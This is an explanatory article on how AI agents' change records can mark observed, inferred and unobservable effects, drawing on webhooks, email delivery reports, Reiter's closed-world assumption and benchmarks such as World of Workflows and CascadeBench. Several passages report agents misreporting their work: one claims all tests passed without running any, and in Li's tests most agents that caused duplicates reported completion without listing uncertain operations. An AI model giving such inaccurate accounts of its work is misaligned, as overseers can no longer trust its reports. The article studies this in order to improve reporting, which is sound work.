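# Stating Known Blind Spots and Uncertainty in Records of AI Agent Effects

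## What an agent's change record can and cannot show

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act as well as answer. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. It can output a request for a tool, such as a database or a mail program, but another program, called the harness, has to carry out the request. The harness calls the model, executes the tool calls, feeds each result back to the model as text, and determines when to stop. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives these definitions and notes that many of the terms have no universally accepted meaning yet.

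A change record describes what an agent changed and what followed. The agent can write it, or the harness can assemble it from its log of tool calls, during the task or afterwards. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) describes systems that track the objects and versions involved, completed operations, returned results and pending items. One of them, InfiAgent, stores plans and tool outputs in a task directory so that an interrupted task can resume from the record.

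Agents' change records vary in how much they preserve. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records a database call but not the query or the returned data, so nobody can reconstruct the action even though it appears in the log.

Even a log with every field intact mainly records actions, but most readers care about effects. An effect is any change in a system, or in what people know or do, that results from an agent's action. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight booking. An agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

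### A schedule change in a shared tracker

Suppose an agent moves the due dates of 12 tasks in a shared project tracker and then emails the new schedule to five people. The tracker returns the new date for each task and the mail server accepts all five messages, so as far as the agent can tell, the job is done.

The tracker can also send changes to other programs. Only an administrator can list those connections, so the agent, which has an ordinary account, cannot. The five recipients can forward the email to anyone.

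Linear's *Webhooks*, the documentation of one commercial tracker, describes webhooks as messages that the tracker sends to an outside address whenever someone creates, updates or removes data. The receiving program might then start a software build, update another system or write to a chat channel. Only workspace administrators, or applications with administrator rights, can read the list of webhooks. If the receiving program does not respond, Linear tries again after one minute, then after an hour, then after six hours, so a reaction to a changed date may begin long after the agent has stopped.

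Email delivery reports have a similar limit. *Delivery Status Notifications* (Moore and Vaudreuil, 2003), the internet standard for machine-readable delivery reports, provides for reports of failed, delayed and successful delivery, and for a report that a message has passed into a mail environment that may send no reports at all. None of these reports covers what a recipient does with a delivered message.

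A watcher is an automation, subscription or person that reacts to a changed object. The observation boundary is the limit of what the agent and its logging could detect, given their access, instruments and time. The tracker's connections are a known blind spot because they lie beyond that boundary and the agent has reason to know it. If a colleague's script copies the tracker into a spreadsheet every night and the agent has no hint of it, the spreadsheet is an unlisted gap, a place where effects occurred that the record's writer did not know to mention. Better wording can help with a known blind spot, but not with an unlisted gap, because the writer does not know there is anything to describe.

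### Observed, inferred, unobservable, unmentioned

For any one effect, the record can hold one of four things.

| Status of the effect | What the tracker record might contain | What the entry rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | "Task 7 is due on 14 May. The agent read the date back after the change." | A reading of the changed object |
| Inferred | "The five recipients should have the new schedule." | The mail server's acceptance, plus the usual behaviour of mail |
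| Could not observe | "Other programs may have received the new dates. The agent's account cannot list them." | Knowledge of a limit on access |
| Unmentioned | No entry about forwarding | Unknown to the reader |

An entry of the third kind is a caveat: a statement that names a known blind spot or an uncertain effect.

The first two rows are easy to confuse, and some agents do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares claims in coding agents' reports with the logs of the same sessions. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed. The log contained twelve actions, all of them file reads or text searches over the test files, so the agent had not run any tests. The paper suggests, fairly charitably, that the agent may have believed it had reached the state it described and reported it as though it had seen it happen. In the tracker case, an agent would make the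 same mistake if it reported that "everyone now knows the new dates" when it had seen only five acceptances by a mail server.

A bare success message can also lead a writer to assume wrongly that nothing else changed. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) includes instructions for a model that checks an agent's picture of the world after each write. The instructions warn that a tool may return only "success" and hide side effects, and that "thin feedback does not prove nothing else changed". The writer also cannot safely rely on a prediction of the side effects. In *World of Workflows* (2026), a simulated business system with more than 4,000 built-in rules, the frontier models of the time consistently failed to predict the side effects of their own actions.

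An entry should therefore include its basis. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends much the same for claims of completion, along with a statement of what remains unverified.

### "No effect", "no effect found" and "not checked"

Suppose a project manager wants to know whether the new dates reached the company's billing program, which might be one of the tracker's watchers. An entry of "no effect" means that the program wasn't affected. "No effect found" means that somebody searched and found nothing, so its reliability depends on where and when they searched. "Not checked" means only that the writer didn't look. If the record leaves out the billing program, the manager can't tell which of the three applies.

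In a health record, a blank allergy list could mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked, and the next person to prescribe needs to know which. The terminology of HL7, a health data standards body, therefore has separate codes for why a list is empty. The strongest, "Nil known", is a clinical judgment after reasonable investigation that there are no known items, which does not rule out unknown ones. Under its definition, a computer must not enter it by default when other information is missing. "Not asked" means that nobody investigated, and another code marks information that somebody withheld.

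Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes a similar scheme for the evidence that an agent gathers while it runs. Each required item gets a status: resolved with a value, empty match (the lookup worked and found nothing), lookup error, or stale. Song wants to prevent one status from being silently converted into another, such as when an agent diagnoses "no outage" because it couldn't reach the monitoring data. In Song's view, whether an empty match counts as a real negative depends on how much the source covers.

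Suppose an agent asks a tracker for its list of connected programs. If the tracker denies the request, the lookup returns an error, and the agent should record "not checked". But a tracker might instead return an empty list because the agent's account isn't allowed to see connections. The lookup succeeds, and the agent might record "no connected programs" when it only knows that its account can't see any.

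*Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) sets strict rules for concluding from a log that an agent never fulfilled an obligation. A checker must cover the whole supplied record, return a negative review for every page, and confirm that a deadline existed. An incomplete or uncertain search does not qualify. Even a full reading does not show that the log captured every channel through which the agent could have acted.

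A check can miss an effect because of when it runs, as well as where it looks. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) replayed fixed tool calls against a service that acknowledged a write at once but applied it up to a quarter of a second later. A check made when the run ended missed the write in all 150 trials with a delay, while a check that waited for the operation to finish found it in all 150. They imposed the delays by design, so the counts do not show how often this happens in practice. They do show that a check can correctly report "not found" even though it would be wrong to conclude that the write had no effect. They propose that evaluators keep a list of operations that may still be open when a run ends, but add that an empty list would not establish that no relevant effect exists.

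### The closed-world and open-world readings

In database theory, *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) named the two possible ways to interpret what a record leaves out. The closed-world assumption treats anything the database does not contain or imply as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown.

Reiter's everyday example is an airline timetable. If no entry connects Vancouver with Toulouse on Air Canada flight 103, a traveller correctly concludes that the flight does not go there. In a smaller example, a database has four teachers (a, b, c, d) and three students (A, B, C), and lists four facts: a teaches A, a teaches B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. A query for the teachers who do not teach B returns c and d on the closed reading but nobody on the open reading, because the database does not prove that any teacher does not teach B. To get c and d out of an open-world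 database, someone would have to enter the negative facts too. With 12 possible teacher-student pairs, that means eight negatives on top of the four positives, and in larger domains the negatives generally far outnumber the positives.

The closed-world rule adds "not P(c)" for every basic statement P(c) that the database could make but does not prove. This saves an enormous amount of writing, but it assumes, as Reiter states plainly, that whoever built the database has no gaps in their knowledge. If the builder left out a pair because they did not know whether a teaches C, the rule would conclude that a does not teach C. Reiter thought the assumption warranted in most applications. It is warranted for a timetable, since the airline decides which flights exist. It is not warranted for an agent with an ordinary account, since the agent does not decide which connections the tracker has.

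The closed reading can also contradict a record that states an uncertain effect. If a database's only entry is "P(a) or P(b)", it proves neither P(a) nor P(b), so the closed-world rule adds both "not P(a)" and "not P(b)", which together contradict the entry. Suppose a colleague tells the agent that the tracker feeds either the billing program or the shared calendar, but cannot remember which, and the agent records this. A reader who applies the rule to the record concludes that neither program received anything. Reiter showed that this contradiction cannot arise in consistent Horn databases, which exclude "either/or" entries of this kind. A plain list of observed changes avoids the contradiction, but a list with an "either/or" entry may not.

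A record can be enough to answer one question but not another. *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026) describes a log with one visible event, in which a system accepts route A at time 10. The log has no marker to show that it is complete, so the route at time 20 is uncertain. The log may end there, leaving the route as A, or an unseen event at time 20 may have changed it to B. The visible log would be the same either way. The first route was A in both cases, so the log does give a firm answer about that. A visible entry from after time 20 would also make the route at time 20 certain, because the log is in time order and no earlier entry could then be missing.

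A coverage statement can serve as that marker in a change record by specifying which systems, effects and period the record covers and which it does not. The tracker record might begin: "This record lists every edit the agent made in the tracker between 10:00 and 10:20. It does not cover programs that receive data from the tracker, or anything recipients did with the email." The closed reading is fair for the edits described in the first sentence, so if the record does not list a task, the agent did not edit it during that period. If the record does not mention an effect outside that coverage, a reader cannot tell whether it happened.

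Digital signatures can show a record's integrity, meaning that nobody altered the entries, but not its completeness, meaning that it has everything within its stated scope. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that all the signatures stay valid when an action is omitted. The writer therefore needs other grounds for saying that the record lists "every" action.

### False assurance and alarm fatigue

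False assurance is a reader's unwarranted belief that nothing happened beyond what the record lists. It results from a closed-world reading of a record whose writer didn't know all the effects. The project manager reads "12 due dates moved, five emails sent", concludes that the change is easy to undo, and moves the dates back. But the record omits the invoices that the billing program has already issued on the new schedule.

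Other agents also read records and can be misled in the same way. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), agents overclaimed much less when tool responses included a statement of their limits, except when the responses were about provenance. In one experiment in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), an agent took over a task partway through, with a record that contained a success receipt for an earlier step. The receipt raised the task success rate by 10 percentage points when the step had taken effect and lowered it by 17 points when it had not.

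Listing everything the agent could not see can fill a record with effects that never happened. Suppose the agent changes the dates of 12 tasks, and 20 programs might be connected to the tracker. There are then 240 possible effects of the form "this program received the new date of that task". If two of the programs receive every change, 24 of these effects are real. The agent cannot tell which 24, so a complete record would need 240 lines marked "not checked". Every line would be accurate, but 216 of them would be about effects that did not happen.

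Readers of such a record may develop alarm fatigue, the decline in attention and response that follows many unimportant warnings. A manager who has scrolled past the same caveats on thirty earlier schedule changes will probably scroll past them when the billing program is watching the schedule for changes. Removing caveats could reduce this fatigue, but a reader inclined to the closed-world reading will take each omission to mean "no effect".

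Cutting the caveats to a few may even do harm. A careful reader might think a record with no caveats is unfinished. But if it has two well-chosen ones, the reader may assume that someone looked for gaps and found only those, which applies the closed-world rule to the caveats.

A coverage statement eases the problem, since one sentence about connected programs can replace 240 lines. But a statement that short has to be general. "Programs that receive data from the tracker" covers both the billing program and a chat channel that nobody reads, while the manager who is about to move the dates back needs to know about the billing program specifically.

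## How effects of an agent's action go unobserved

A writer that states why it could not see an effect can often make a general caveat, such as "Programs that receive data from the tracker", more specific. The reader then knows where to look or whom to ask. An effect can go unobserved for at least seven reasons, and each justifies a different caveat in the tracker record.

| Cause of the gap | Caveat it justifies |
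|---|---|
| Rules that run inside the tracker | "The agent read back the 12 due dates. It did not check whether the tracker's rules changed other fields." |
| Systems the agent has no permission to read | "The agent's account cannot list connected programs. An administrator can." |
| People who forward or act on a message | "Five people received the new schedule. The agent cannot see what they did with it." |
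| Effects that occur after the record closes | "This record closed at 10:20. The tracker may keep sending updates to other programs for hours." |
| Actions outside the logging path | "The log lists each request once. The software that sends requests may have repeated some." |
| Truncated results | "The search returned 50 tasks, which is its limit. There may be more." |
| A timeout on the agent's own write | "The mail server did not confirm the fifth email. It may have gone out, or may still go out." |

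An effect can go unobserved for more than one reason. If an agent's action causes the billing program to issue invoices overnight, the agent misses them because it lacks permission to see the connection to that program and because its record closes before the invoices are issued. Noting the missing permission is more useful here than noting when the record closed, since an administrator can then check the connection before the invoices go out.

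### Rules, permissions and people

In business software, rules can make a change to one field set another field, create a record or start an approval. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (Laradji, 2026) points out that each organisation writes its own rules and revises them over time, so what an agent learned in one company's tracker may be wrong in another's. One rule can also trigger another. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026) describes cascades with dozens of intermediate steps, some of which start timers or schedule notifications. Models predict such effects better when they can read the rules, but a prediction is still an inference. A caveat about unobserved effects should specify which fields and records the agent read again after its change, because "verified the change" could mean only that the due date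 it edited is correct.

A missing permission is easier to describe if the system openly refuses the request. The caveat should identify the account the agent used and who has more access. A project manager who reads only "other programs may have received the dates" has reason to worry but may not know what to do. Adding "an administrator can list them" lets the manager ask for the list.

Even with every permission, the agent could not see what the five recipients do. If one of them phones a supplier to move a visit to fit the new date for task 7, neither the tracker nor the mail server records the call. The agent cannot list effects like this, but it can list the recipients and what they received, so that the manager knows whom to tell if he or she later moves the dates back.

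### Late effects and unlogged actions

A record has to close at some point, and some effects begin after that. As described earlier, Linear's tracker can retry a message to another program six hours after a failed attempt. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) includes a simpler case, in which a tool returns a timeout for a command that is still running. An agent that treats the timeout as a failure may close its record before the command finishes.

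The caveat for late effects should give the closing time, any operations still open then, and the latest time those operations could take effect, if known. Li (2026) notes in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that few services document such a limit.

Some actions never reach the log. The software that sends an agent's requests may resend an unanswered request without telling the model. Li tested this with six simulated services, including billing, mail and software deployment, and introduced faults. When the sending software silently retried failed requests up to three times, the share of episodes in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. In another test, the network delivered a single request twice and returned one success message. Frontier models caused a duplicate in 74% of those episodes. No error prompted a check, and a log of the model's tool calls would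 show one call and one success.

An agent that does not know its harness retries requests cannot write a caveat about the retries, so the record usually doesn't list this gap. The harness's developers may know about the retries, and they can add a standing caveat to every record. They can do the same for scripts, because if an agent runs a script that sends 12 requests, a log of tool calls may contain only the command that started the script.

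### Truncated results

An agent can also miss an effect in data it requested, because the harness may shorten a long result before the model receives it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined 11,189 tool results from one deployed harness, which had shortened 3,827, about a third. The harness kept only the beginning of any result longer than 6,000 characters, so whether the model received a piece of information depended on its position in the result. Within the shortened results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of 742 calls and another in 4.7%. If an agent in that harness asked which tasks depend on the ones it had moved, it might receive the tasks' names but not their dependencies.

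Truncation is much rarer in some other systems. *TurnCost* (2026) found truncation markers in 518 of 56,164 tool outputs from coding agents (0.92%). One harness it discusses, SWE-agent, has a default limit of 100,000 characters, and its tools are designed to return short results.

A marker at least shows the agent that something is missing. In *TurnCost*, when the marker came with advice on how to narrow the search, agents narrowed it in 76.9% of cases. They did so in 44.0% of cases with a marker alone, although there were only 50 of those.

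Tools can also return partial results that look complete. *Who Verifies the Tools?* describes an archive search that fetched at most 20 documents and then reported "Found 20 document(s)". The archive held 4,772 matches for the year 1920. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, found that many failures came from valid responses that covered only part of a resource, for example because of limits on fields or pages. An agent that assumes such a response is complete has no reason to add a caveat.

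A success status does not show that the agent received the complete response. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) classifies a valid response cut off by a length limit as a type of success. The record should therefore state how many items the agent read and, if known, how many there were. If the number of results equals the tool's limit, there is good reason to suspect that more exist.

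### Whether a write took effect

Suppose that, in another run, the agent asks the mail server to send the fifth email and the request times out because no answer arrives within the time allowed. The server may never have received the request, it may have sent the email but failed to deliver the confirmation, or it may still be processing the request and send the email later. As Li explains, the agent sees the same timeout in all three cases.

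An error message can be just as ambiguous. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested agents with a server error that was the same whether or not the write had succeeded. An agent could therefore fail by repeating a write that had succeeded or by not repeating one that had failed.

The agent can check the Sent folder. If the email is there, the server sent it. If it is not, *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives three possible explanations: the request failed permanently, it is still running, or it succeeded but the search results are not yet up to date. In the first case, the recipient gets the email only if the agent sends it again, but in the other two, sending it again gives the recipient two copies.

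Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem if a request can be delayed indefinitely. Suppose an agent's rule guarantees that an email is sent within 10 minutes even if the first request is lost. When that happens, the agent must resend the email within those 10 minutes. Now suppose the first request is delayed by 20 minutes instead. During the first 10 minutes, every check gives the same result as if the request had been lost, so the agent resends, and the recipient eventually gets two emails. The argument works for any time limit T, as long as the delay is longer than T plus the time the search takes to catch up.

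If the maximum delay is known, the agent can wait that long plus the search's lag, then check. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes led to exactly the right number of actions in 99% of Li's episodes. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour did so in only 84%. Li chose the distribution of delays, so the 84% is not a measurement of any real service.

Checking before retrying works well when the effect is already visible. In *UndoBench* (2026), a program that simply retried after a lost confirmation caused a duplicate in all 400 trials on five workflows without duplicate protection. In Li's experiments, the six frontier models caused duplicates in only 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked first. When the original request was still in progress, however, they caused duplicates in 56% of episodes. Duplicates became more common when Li removed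 the instruction to perform every action exactly once.

Models sometimes did better when they could not check whether a write had taken effect than when they could check only unreliably. Across several kinds of fault, frontier models duplicated 13% of the writes they could not look up, compared with 28% to 31% of the unprotected writes they could look up. They asked a human operator in 87% of episodes when they had no way to check, but when they could check, they tended to trust a search that could not yet show the effect.

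The agents' final reports seldom revealed the problem, even though Li gave them a place to list operations with an uncertain outcome. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, and in 80% it did so without listing any uncertain operations.

Some services let a sender attach an idempotency key, a label that stops the service from carrying out the same request twice. An agent can then safely resend a request with the same key until it gets a confirmation. When Li offered keys for every write, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

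An idempotency key prevents duplicate actions, but it does not by itself show whether an action happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed a program immediately after its action had taken effect. A version that used keys but did not check the target system after restarting caused no duplicates, but in all 100 trials it could not determine whether the action had happened. This was a controlled test on one machine at a time, but it shows why a record should not list an action as sent when it is only known to have been sent at most once.

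The wording of the entry should therefore depend on what the agent has observed.

| What the agent observed | What the record can state |
|---|---|
| A timeout only | "The fifth email may have gone out, or may still go out." |
| A timeout, then no email in the Sent folder | "The agent did not find the email at 10:09. It may still go out, or the folder may be out of date." |
| A timeout, then the email in the Sent folder | "The server sent the fifth email. The agent found it at 10:09." |
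| A final status showing that the request ended without effect | "The fifth email did not go out." |
| A confirmation after resending with the original key | "The server sent the fifth email once." |

The fourth entry requires a service that tracks the request itself and can tell a failed request from a pending one. If the agent resends the email without a key and then gets a confirmation, it can record only that at least one copy went out.

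### What database changes reveal in World of Workflows

*World of Workflows* tests how much agents miss when software rules act out of sight. It uses a free test version of ServiceNow, a commercial platform for managing IT support, equipment and user accounts. The system contains mock data, built-in rules and 55 active workflows, which are automations that can involve several steps.

Agents act through tools and receive one of two kinds of observation. The first is the tool response alone, which may be a success message, an error code or a requested record. The second adds an audit log, which lists the database changes that followed the call, including those made by hidden workflows. Each entry gives the table, column, old value and new value, but not the rule that caused the change.

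#### The asset-clearance example

In the main example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment, D and E, to user X. When a user's equipment changes, one workflow lowers their clearance by one level if they have more than three items. When a user's clearance changes, a second workflow removes any item that requires a higher clearance than they now have. A separate policy forbids assigning equipment to a user whose clearance is too low.

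To see how these rules interact, suppose X has clearance level 3 and three items that require level 1, while D and E each require level 3.

1. The agent checks X's clearance and assigns D. The assignment is allowed, and the tool reports success.
2. X now has four items, so the first workflow lowers X's clearance to level 2.
3. The lower clearance triggers the second workflow, which removes D.
4. The agent assigns E on the basis of its earlier check. X's clearance is now too low, so the assignment violates the policy, but the tool reports success again.
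5. X has four items once more. The first workflow lowers X's clearance to level 1, and the second removes E.

X ends up with neither D nor E, and with a clearance two levels lower than before. The agent received two success messages, but if it recorded "D and E are now assigned to X", the record would be wrong about both.

Before assigning E, the agent could have learned of the lower clearance and the removal of D by checking the audit log or reading X's record again. If it did neither, the correct entry is "not checked", because "could not observe" would wrongly imply that the information was out of reach.

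#### One update, 88 audit entries

The paper also includes the audit log for an update to an incident, which is a report of an IT problem. A single call produced 88 entries in four tables, 78 created and 10 modified. Besides the incident, the changes affected tables for performance metrics and service-level agreements, which set deadlines for dealing with a problem.

The update tool lets an agent set at most 13 fields, so at least 75 of the 88 entries must have come from the platform. Each entry describes one field, so a single new record can account for several entries. Many readers would not care that the platform filled in a metrics field, but a support manager might care that a deadline had changed. Copying the whole log into a change record would make the record more complete, but would also make the deadline change harder to find.

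#### Results on the 50 agentic tasks

*World of Workflows* gave four models 50 tasks that took an average of 13 actions. The tasks came from 10 templates, each designed around a constraint, such as a rule against assigning a user more than three active incidents. The benchmark counted how often a model reached the goal and how often it did so without violating a constraint.

| Model | Goal reached, tool responses | Goal reached without a violation, tool responses | Goal reached, audit logs | Goal reached without a violation, audit logs |
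|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With tool responses alone, the models completed 2% to 8% of the 50 tasks without a violation. With audit logs, which showed the changes clearly, they completed 14% to 30%. But the number of runs that reached the goal while violating a constraint barely changed across the four models, from 49 of 200 with tool responses to 47 with audit logs. The models often lost track of users and incidents as the logs grew, and they generally did not try to reverse violations.

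In another test, which was closer to writing a change record, models read a finished sequence of actions and had to identify both the violated constraint and the action responsible. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 4% of cases with tool responses and 42% with audit logs. In a separate comparison with only one violation to find, the four models succeeded in 10% to 20% of cases without the logs and 70% to 80% with them. A model writing a change record from tool responses alone will therefore miss most of these effects, even if it reads them carefully.

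#### Predicting the missing changes

The models could not make up for missing logs by predicting what the platform would do. The benchmark scored each predicted list of changes by dividing the number of changes it shared with the real list by the number that appeared in either list. GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both averaged 22%.

The paper's main finding is that models predicted too few changes. For example, they missed that creating an incident also updates a metrics table. In the detailed results, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed far too few changes, while Gemini 3 Pro listed about the right number but often the wrong ones. A record should therefore not present a list of predicted effects as complete.

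Newer models may do better. Nair and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 41% on the same benchmark's prediction task. However, Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% in their tests, compared with 22% in the original paper, so differences in setup probably explain part of the improvement.

#### Limits of the evidence

The benchmark tested models released during 2025 on one platform. The four models in the 50-task test date from late that year, but some in the single-violation comparison are older. Experts studied the hidden rules and designed sequences of actions that would lead to violations, so the percentages measure how agents handled these designed cases, not how often hidden effects cause problems in ordinary work.

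Even the audit logs were incomplete. The researchers removed system tables from them, where one action could cause hundreds of changes, because they considered those changes unhelpful for common business tasks. A database log also cannot show what someone did after reading a notification. Many agents will not even have audit logs, because the logs can be expensive and slow to use and often require more access than an ordinary account has.

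## Finding the automations and people that a change may reach

An agent without an audit log can still search for programs and people that might react to its change. It can then name some of them and say where it could not look.

The search has four steps:

1. Identify the changed object and anything that contains it or refers to it. A task belongs to a project and a workspace, and other tasks may depend on it.
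2. Query the triggers, subscriptions and sharing settings of each of these.
3. Note which queries the system refused, and which questions no query can answer.
4. For each question, write one of four results: some found, none found, not permitted to look, or no way to look.

For the schedule change and the email, the entries might look like this:

| Result | Tracker | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Some found | "Priya and Tom follow task 7. The tracker notifies them when its date changes." | "The email links to the schedule, which anyone in the company can open." |
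| None found | "The agent read all of the project's automation rules at 10:02. None of them used due dates." | "None of the five addresses is a mailing list in the company directory." |
| Not permitted to look | "The agent's account cannot list webhooks. A workspace administrator can." | "The agent cannot read the recipients' forwarding rules. A mail administrator may be able to." |
| No way to look | "A program can read the tracker without registering with it. No query lists such programs." | "No query shows whether a recipient told someone else about the new dates. The recipients would know." |

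A "some found" entry identifies a watcher but doesn't establish that the change had an effect. Tom, for example, may never open the notification. A "none found" entry needs to include what the agent read and when.

The difference between "not permitted to look" and "no way to look" matters to the manager, who can fix a missing permission by asking an administrator but otherwise has to ask around. The colleague's nightly script, which copies the tracker into a spreadsheet, falls under "no way to look". The agent still doesn't know the script exists, but a manager who reads the entry might remember it.

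If possible, the agent should search before it makes the change, because it's easier to warn the owner of a billing program than to correct its invoices.

### What GitHub reveals about webhooks

On GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, each project's repository can have webhooks, which notify other programs when certain events occur. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository webhooks*, a program needs read permission for webhooks to list them. Each entry includes the receiving address, whether the webhook is active, and which events trigger it. An agent that has only edited an issue can therefore disregard a webhook that responds only to new code.

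The only error listed for this request is 404, "Resource not found". GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API* explains that GitHub also returns a 404 when a request for a private resource lacks proper authentication, to avoid confirming that a private repository exists, so the error doesn't show that the repository has no webhooks. If an agent has just edited a file in the repository, the repository exists, and a lack of permission is the more likely explanation. A mistyped address also produces a 404, so the agent should check the address first. GitHub provides a response header that names the permissions a request needs, and the agent can copy those into its caveat.

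GitHub returns up to 30 webhooks per page by default, so an agent that receives exactly 30 should request the next page.

Even a complete list of the repository's own webhooks may not include every webhook that receives its events. GitHub's *Types of webhooks* describes webhooks that cover all the repositories in an organization or enterprise, and apps that receive events from repositories they can access. To list an organization's webhooks, a user must be an owner or have a special permission. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for organization webhooks* states that even these users cannot list webhooks created by OAuth apps (outside programs that users have authorised), and that these apps can list only the webhooks they created themselves.

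An accurate entry might therefore be: "The agent found no webhooks on this repository. It could not list the organization's webhooks and did not check for apps."

GitHub also lets an agent with the same read permission list a repository webhook's deliveries. Each entry gives the time, the event and the receiving program's response. With this list, the agent can replace "the billing program may have received the change" with "the billing program received the change at 10:06". The agent still doesn't know what the program did next, because a response of "OK" may mean only that the message arrived.

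### What a declaration of side effects covers

Some platforms let developers declare whether a program or tool has side effects, which could save an agent part of the search.

Kubernetes, which manages programs running across many computers, can call programs known as admission webhooks when it receives a request to change something. A webhook can reject or modify the request before Kubernetes saves the change. Its configuration includes a field called `sideEffects`, which an example in Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* sets to `None`. The unofficial notes *Admission Controllers* list the other values as `NoneOnDryRun`, `Some` and `Unknown`. `NoneOnDryRun` means that the webhook has no side effects during a trial request, which Kubernetes processes without saving.

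For a Kubernetes webhook, a side effect is a change to something other than the object in the request, such as a count of how much storage a team has used. A webhook whose side effects are declared as `None` can therefore still edit the object itself. The declaration also doesn't cover programs that react after Kubernetes saves the object. Whoever configures the webhook sets this value, so it could be wrong.

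An agent also can't assume there are no admission webhooks just because nobody in the company wrote one. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* advises administrators to check for webhooks, because third-party applications may use them.

The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, has an annotation called `openWorldHint`. A tool's developer sets it to true if the tool may interact with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does, and to false if the tool's domain is closed, as it is for a tool that stores an agent's notes. The standard describes its annotations as hints that may be inaccurate, and warns against relying on them when they come from an untrusted server.

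Even a hint set in good faith may not help an agent identify watchers. The developer of a tool that edits tasks might reasonably set the hint to false because the tool communicates only with the tracker, even though the tracker can then send the new date to the billing program. If the hint is set to true, the agent has a reason to search for watchers but doesn't know which ones exist.

### CascadeBench: predicting effects from rules

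An agent that can read a system's rules and its list of watchers can try to work out what a change will do. Nair and colleagues built a benchmark called CascadeBench to test this on ServiceNow, the platform used in *World of Workflows*. Most of them work for the company that makes ServiceNow.

For each set of examples, a language model invents a business process, such as buying from vendors, with up to 10 database tables. It then writes a chain of three to seven business rules, which are scripts that run automatically when a record changes. A single action sets off the chain. The researchers' software checks the rules, loads them onto a live ServiceNow system and performs the action. The platform's audit log records what changed, and a second log records which rule caused each change. The software then resets the system for the next example.

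The researchers invented the tables so that models can't rely on memorized details of ServiceNow's standard ones. They also left out timestamps, identifiers and other bookkeeping fields, because most readers would learn little about the business from them.

A model receives the action, the relevant records and the structure of the tables, and must list every field that will change, with its new value. Its score is the overlap between the predicted and actual lists, as in *World of Workflows*:

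overlap = correct predictions / (predicted changes + actual changes − correct predictions)

In one example involving an invoice, a model predicted 22 changes and got 15 right, but 44 changes actually occurred. The overlap is 15 / (22 + 44 − 15), or 29%. Missed changes and false predictions both lower this score, so a model can't raise it by predicting that everything will change.

Nair and colleagues tested models without the rules, with all the relevant rules supplied, and as "discovery agents" that had to find the rules themselves.

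| Model | No rules | Discovery agent | Rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 32.1% | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 32.0% | 40.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3% | 29.7% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4% | 31.2% | 41.4% |

Supplying the rules roughly quadrupled the scores, but the best was only 42%. The same models scored 58% to 62% with the rules on a looser measure that requires the right table and field but not the new value. This measure is arguably the better guide for a change record, because an agent that knows which field may have changed can look up its value.

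#### Three tiers of predictability

Nair and colleagues divide effects into three tiers according to what someone would need to know to predict them.

| Tier | What determines the effect | Example | No rules | Discovery agent | Rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The table's structure, including default values | A new user's account starts as active | 56–58% | 63–66% | 63–68% |
| 2 | A chain of readable rules | A top-priority incident starts a timer and sends a notification | 0–4% | 62–65% | 64–69% |
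| 3 | How the platform executes the rules | Two rules run at the same time, and the result depends on which finishes first | 0% | 47–55% | 56–60% |

The percentages are for the four models above. Without the rules, the models could predict default values but almost none of the effects of rules. An agent that has seen only a table's structure should therefore not assume that a change will affect only that table.

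The drop in tier 3 is harder to interpret, and some of it may come from stricter scoring. The researchers used the looser score for tiers 1 and 2, but in tier 3 a prediction also needed the right value. The tier 3 test also covered only cases where several rules wrote different values to the same field, because the audit log didn't contain enough information about other timing effects. The whole comparison used 37 examples.

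### Reading the rules or learning them in advance

A discovery agent makes its prediction without performing the action. It has one tool, which queries the platform's tables, and can call it up to 15 times. It typically reads:

- the business rules that might respond to the action
- the current values in the affected record
- the values that each field allows
- the definitions of any deadlines that might start or stop.

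It then determines which rules' conditions would be met and lists the changes they would make. In the main comparison, this recovered about 70% of the improvement that came from supplying the rules.

The alternative is to train a model on past changes to learn how the system behaves. Nair and colleagues trained three smaller open-weight models on examples from 27,243 recorded changes in 64 artificial organisations. On test cases similar to the training data, one model reached 92% and another 82%. Both fell to about 40% on CascadeBench, which has unfamiliar tables and rules. All of these tests supplied the rules. Without the rules, the three trained models scored 10% to 12% on CascadeBench, about the same as models with no such training.

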